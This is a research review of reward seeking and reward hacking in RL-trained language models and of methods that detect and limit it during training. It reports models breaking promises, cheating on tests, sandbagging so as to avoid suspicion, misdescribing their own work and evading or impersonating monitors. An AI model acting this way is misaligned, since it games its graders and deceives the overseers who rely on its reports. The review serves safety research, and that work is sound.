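Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They tested three aspects of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

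The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gap between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the growth wasn't simply due to later checkpoints absorbing all the documents better. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

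Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
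|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing did not create the dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewards honesty removed most of it, even though the same documents claimed that leadership wanted the opposite. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

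This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and it doesn't show why the model follows the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same team, leaves open whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The argument that they are is strongest for models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

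### The attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 suits a replication because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on these checkpoints during an AI safety course and not finding the effect.

One possible reason is the training. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be strongest in models that get a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with clear cues about grading, such as code with unit tests. Code made up only about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model, but the share for o3 is unknown.

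The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could just mean that the documents didn't work. The measured effect can be small even in a model known to hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit-test files. For one feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned reward-seeking more slowly. The documents were also about OpenAI, whose leadership may have little influence on a model from another company.

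RLVR did change how Olmo responds to tests. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the model almost never remarked during pretraining that it might be in a test. Such remarks became much more common after training on example answers, dropped sharply after preference training and rose again with RLVR. They roughly doubled between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had about three more weeks of RLVR. Olmo 3.1 also occasionally took shortcuts on the logic tasks from Helff and colleagues, which Olmo 3 never did. So Olmo could have become more aware of tests, and slightly more prone to hacking, without becoming more inclined to follow its grader's preferences.

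The null result would be more convincing if the same documents produced a large gap in an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader. It is still a reason not to assume that every RLVR run produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the o3 measurements.

### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) supports the view that a model trained to cheat on code can learn something broader than that trick. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this and related work, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task.

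Inoculation prompting reduces the spread by telling the model in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable in this exercise, so the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with the instructions. The protection is partial. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), which found that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment using open models. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and keeping the reasoning in the required format earned 1. Some models learned about the hacks from the prompt and others from synthetic documents. The worst examples of misconduct came from the prompted models, but some of the document-trained models misbehaved more often. One of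 the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, so Olmo models can also become misaligned once they have learned to hack. Misconduct was also more common in runs without a training penalty, in which the model reasoned openly about the hack.

How far hacking spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models also hacked more on exploits they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen3 models generalized much less. In the experiments with Redwood's models, the documents never mentioned editing tests, yet the models that hacked followed the grader more, even on trivial matters such as list comprehensions.

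Anthropic looked for the same tendency inside its models and described the results in its 2026 system cards. As Højmark and colleagues report, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented more and less hackable environments differently, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, though it could have done so partly in legitimate ways, such as by helping the model work out what an ambiguous task required.

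Meinke's real-world example of reward-seeking is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training presumably never rewarded breaking into another company's systems, so a trick learned in training would not explain the attack well. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

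### How little of this involves LLM judges

Redwood trained its models on unit tests that the models could edit, and the AI Security Institute's models also earned their main reward by passing tests. Both setups used exact checks in flawed environments. o3's graders are unknown, so the rise in grader-following is no better evidence against soft verifiers than o3's invented actions are.

The trained models that praised their own compliance with a rubric or an invented usage policy wrote as if they were addressing a judge. The experiments did not test whether they were aiming at the grader or had picked up a habit that happened to earn rewards.

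Judges may encourage reward-seeking more than sound exact checks do, because a model can raise its score by guessing what the judge scores highly, without improving the answer. If the grader is a proof checker, the model still has to produce the proof, even if it thinks about the checker. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with an exact check and another with a judge on the same tasks, then compare their grader gaps.

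### Cheating in released models

Cheating was common in mid-2026. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where a model passes by finding a secret string. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the string from the evaluation's own files. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. METR, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model tested in the same set-up.

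By the end of the year, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had become far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a planted shortcut. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

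Some of the improvement may come from recognizing the tests. On one honeypot, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. We would expect this if Fable 5.2 holds back when it thinks someone is grading its conduct. But the added line could also work as a hint that conduct matters in this task. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

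Other observations suggest the same thing. On an ordinary programming task whose flaws were not planted as bait, Fable 5.2 did much of its work outside the part that the grader measured and tuned its solution to the test cases. It also misdescribed some of its honeypot solutions, claiming slightly different numbers from those in its code, which at first made peralice think that the graders had flagged honest work by mistake. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

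Anthropic's audits found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A judge model assigned these scores from readings of each Claude model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in cheating would remain when the model doesn't suspect a test.

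## Detecting and limiting the damage during training

Developers have good reason to look for reward hacking as it develops during training, because a model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test is hard to check afterward. The training reward can't reveal hacking, because it rises both when answers improve and when the policy gets better at exploiting the grader. Developers need a second measurement that isn't used in training, and a way to act on it without teaching the policy to avoid detection.

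### What an independent grader adds

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every rollout. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool, by citing the features of the case that decided it. There are ten features and 124,416 possible cases, so the program can determine exactly which features mattered. The true reward is an F1 score, which is high only if the policy cites the features that mattered (recall) and few others (precision).

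One weaker verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features matter and the policy cites those three and five others, this verifier gives full marks. The precision is 3/8 and the recall is 1, so the F1 score is only about 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several verifiers, while the exact check scored every rollout without affecting the updates. The model's true reward was 0.73 before this training. The table shows one run per verifier:

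| Verifier used in training | Training reward at the end | True reward on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Exact check with one access rule missing | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| LLM judge that identifies the cited features | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 1.00 | 0.67 |

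Four runs ended with a perfect training reward, but only one of those policies had improved. The run with the lowest training reward had the highest true reward, because its verifier, which was missing a rule, scored explanations too low but still ranked them nearly correctly. The policy trained with the verifier that checked only the decision learned almost nothing, because every rollout soon got the decision right and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

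An audit before training gave some warning of the damage. The researchers showed each verifier pairs of explanations with known true rewards and counted how often it preferred the worse one, with ties counting as half. This misranking rate was 50.4% for the decision-only verifier, no better than chance, 20.8% for the verifier that accepted any sufficient list, and 9.0% for the LLM judge. For the same amount of misranking in the updates, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The LLM judge slightly underrated explanations and had a low misranking rate, which is consistent with it causing no harm in training, though it was tested in only one run.

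In ten further runs with different software and two model families, the verifier that accepted any sufficient list again produced worse policies than the exact check. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The audit is therefore better at identifying dangerous verifiers than at predicting how much harm they will do.

Few tasks have an exact check for every rollout, but developers can have an independent grader score a sample of answers at each checkpoint, or track a signal that is easier to compute, such as the self-internalization gap.

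### How long a planted bias takes to be exploited

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy began to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus without improving its answers.

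They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
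| A fixed format | Step 301 | Never |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote the two unexploited features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, which fits the exposure results for empty answers. The policy also tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already contained it. In the first 60 steps on health questions, successful answers had about the same odds of containing a blessing as unsuccessful ones (a ratio of 1.02), but only 0.57 times the odds of containing self-praise, so the ordinary reward initially discouraged self-praise. Six exploited runs are too few to establish a general rule.

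The self-praise bonus was the slowest bias to appear and did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1%. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the score was 33.3% without a planted bias and 23.7% with the bonus. A pilot run of 400 steps would have missed this bias on both tasks.

### An agent that reads the training logs

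Wang and colleagues also built an agent that used the logs to find when hacking began. It could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, measured how common the shortcut was, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread rapidly.

The agent flagged all six hacked runs. With its best underlying model, its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the fixed format spread slowly and the reference date was uncertain. Versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent, also flagged all six but were mostly less accurate about when hacking began. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed three runs, probably because a change in style shows up only when early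 and late answers are compared.

This success is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors, because the agent also uses its own knowledge, from outside the record, of what a good answer looks like. But all six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also worked from logs and did not intervene in training.

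LLM judges can be good at recognizing hacks in code too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and test files that the agents could read and edit. They kept some tests hidden and had language models judge the finished solutions. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5, as the judge, missed no known hacks by the two agents in the comparison and raised one false alarm. The hidden tests were less reliable. Three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed them because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

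However, the evidence is thin. The comparison included only 12 hacks, and the published rates imply that four were on problems with clear specifications. The researchers didn't review every solution that the judges considered legitimate, so they could have missed other hacks. The agents also weren't training against the judge, which makes detection much easier.

### Repairing the grader or correcting for its errors

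Once developers know about a flaw in a grader, they can repair it. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. In evaluations of tool-using agents, better-protected graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. To repair a soft verifier such as a judge model, developers can fine-tune it on strings that fool it or retrain it on the policy's own answers.

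If developers know how often a grader errs but can't repair it, they can adjust the reward. With a and b again as the false-positive and false-negative rates, and r as the grader's reward of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers (a = 0.3) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1). An accepted answer gets 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.3 / 0.6, or −0.5. A correct answer averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, which is 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, which is 0, the same rewards a perfect grader would give.

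In GRPO, developers have to apply the correction after calculating the advantages, because the advantage formula would otherwise cancel it. The corrected signal also becomes noisy as the grader's accuracy approaches chance, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

Another version needs only the false-negative rate, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about 10% of the rule's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this version scored 31.2 in training with artificial formatting errors, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule's reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The models trained included a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

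The correction probably won't stop a trick that the policy can repeat. Suppose the grader always accepts the string "Thought Process:" as an answer. The formula assumes that a wrong answer has a 30% chance of acceptance, but this one earns a reward of 1.17 every time. The estimated error rates also become outdated as the policy uses the string more often. Nobody has tested either version of the correction on an error that the policy can exploit. The version that needs only the false-negative rate failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

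### Using a trusted check part of the time

A trusted check may take too many resources to run at every training step but still be practical at some steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments, whose main policies had 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that when the perfect verifier was used every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were delayed instead. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. At 256 answers per step, a 500-step run would need about 12,800 trusted verdicts if the verifier were used every ten steps and 64,000 if it were used every second step.

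Developers can get more from each trusted verdict by using it to steer the update away from the errors it reveals. Moya and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but a correct ending, so an answer that copied the hint passed. Before GRPO, the model had been trained on examples that included answers copied from the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

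The researchers then audited some of the accepted answers and changed each update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed any part of this change that would slow the growth in acceptance, so that the probability taken from those errors would go to correct answers instead of rejected ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. This is a large gain, but the task had one obvious trick and the audits were always correct.

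Which answers get checked also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used the model's own majority answers as the answer key. Adding trusted labels to 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

### Penalizing hacks or discarding them

Developers can also add a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks. They can then penalize a flagged answer or discard it so that it doesn't affect the update. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, compared the two methods in training runs with Qwen3-4B.

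The policy solved LeetCode programming problems but could also pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. The untrained model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. Without a monitor, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

Each intervention had three runs of 200 steps. With a perfect monitor, the final hacking rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9% with discarding, and both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding but only one with penalties. But at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding scored about 2.3 points higher at programming than those trained with penalties, because penalties also punish honest answers that the monitor flags by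 mistake.

Discarding fails when the monitor removes so many answers that the missed hacks make up most of what remains. Penalties fail when they are too small. In the benchmark, a correct solution earned 3 points, the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves a hack with an average reward of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer gets a reward of 0.5, which is still less than a hack gets on average. If the monitor never flags honest answers, the penalty must exceed 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33, to make hacking the worse choice. With a penalty of 4, a hack averages −0.1. A larger penalty also does more harm whenever the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer.

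One monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 used as an LLM judge, was 67% accurate at telling hacks from honest answers before training and about 50% accurate during it. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so penalizing the answers it flagged gave some protection, but many honest answers also lost reward. When flagged answers were discarded instead, two of the three runs ended in hacking. In one of those two, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The policy may have learned to evade the judge, though a single run can't establish that.

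A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, did better. Used with penalties, it prevented hacking in all three runs even though its accuracy was only 80%. With a monitor that had 90% accuracy and random errors, hacking still occurred in one run, so overall accuracy again did not predict the outcome.

Gupta and Joshi describe a milder penalty that also uses the model's internal activations. Researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. In training, the penalty cut the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its success rate on LeetCode problems rose from 1.2% to only 12.0%.

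### When the monitor becomes another grader

A penalty makes the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the policy can earn more by hacking less or by hacking in ways the monitor misses. Discarding flagged outputs creates a similar pressure, because only missed hacks can earn a reward. If the policy can find a kind of hack that the monitor misses, training reinforces it.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and return both a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

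When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the policy stopped replacing the tests but removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of its answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor did not flag these removals, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no hacking.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post about the same work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor can be useful early in training but miss hacks later. They cite policies that learned hacks too subtle for an LLM judge to detect, and others that impersonated the judge.

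The experiments don't show how common this is, because Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would backfire. In *Steering RL Training*, most penalty runs didn't end in hacking. But a developer can't tell from the monitor alone whether fewer flagged answers mean less hacking or better evasion. Developers therefore need at least one grader that they use in neither the reward nor the filter.

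### Confining what the policy learns from hacks

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor to decide where the policy stores what it learns and leaves the reward unchanged. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called the retain and forget adapters. Both are active while the policy writes its answers. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

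A flagged hack gets the same reward as a missed one, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the policy's reward. Most of what the policy learns about hacking should also end up in the parameters that the researchers delete. They train the retain adapter separately on ordinary LeetCode problems, which have no loopholes, to make sure that it works alone.

In the numbers task, the policy replaced the tests in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the task that allowed no hacks, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the drop in hacking depended on separating the updates.

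The method also stopped hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. One likely reason is that replacing the tests already earned the full reward, so other hacks had little advantage and never spread. This doesn't explain the results in some smaller tasks, where the policy kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, yet these also became rarer once the forget adapter was removed.

The main drawback is that performance on the intended task was often lower than with penalties. If the policy hacks in every answer, it gets no training on the intended task. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Training the retain adapter separately wasn't essential in the numbers task, but without this step, performance fell to near zero in two of six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model.

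The largest test trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded transcripts instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When instructed to hack on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest transcripts hacked about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods had low hacking rates and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one run. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their monitors were simple programs, so it is unknown how GRAFT would work with an LLM judge.

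### A checklist for a training run

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a reporting protocol for papers, and developers can use most of it as a checklist:

- Record the verifier's version, its settings, how it extracts answers and any limit on the length of its output. Record the grader for the final evaluation separately.
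- Check a sample of the reference answers and tests for mistakes. If the policy first learns from another model's transcripts, keep only those that truly solve the task. In one study, hacks in just 1.2% of such transcripts were enough for two of six models to start hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.
- Measure false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Look for patterns in the errors, try to fool any model used as a verifier, and count the answers for which it returns no valid verdict.
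- Plot an independent grader's score beside the training reward, and report both the final checkpoint and the best one.
- Repeat the run with several random seeds. Report how often the policy succeeds at least once in several attempts as well as in a single attempt.
- Compare the result with runs that use random rewards or reward only the format. Use more than one model family, and include test questions published after the models' training data ends.
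- Break the results down by problem and by category.
- If the policy's own answers serve as the key, measure how many rewards are correct as well as how many answers in the key are correct.
- Publish the verifier's individual verdicts and the code, so that other researchers can look for errors that the developers didn't think to test.
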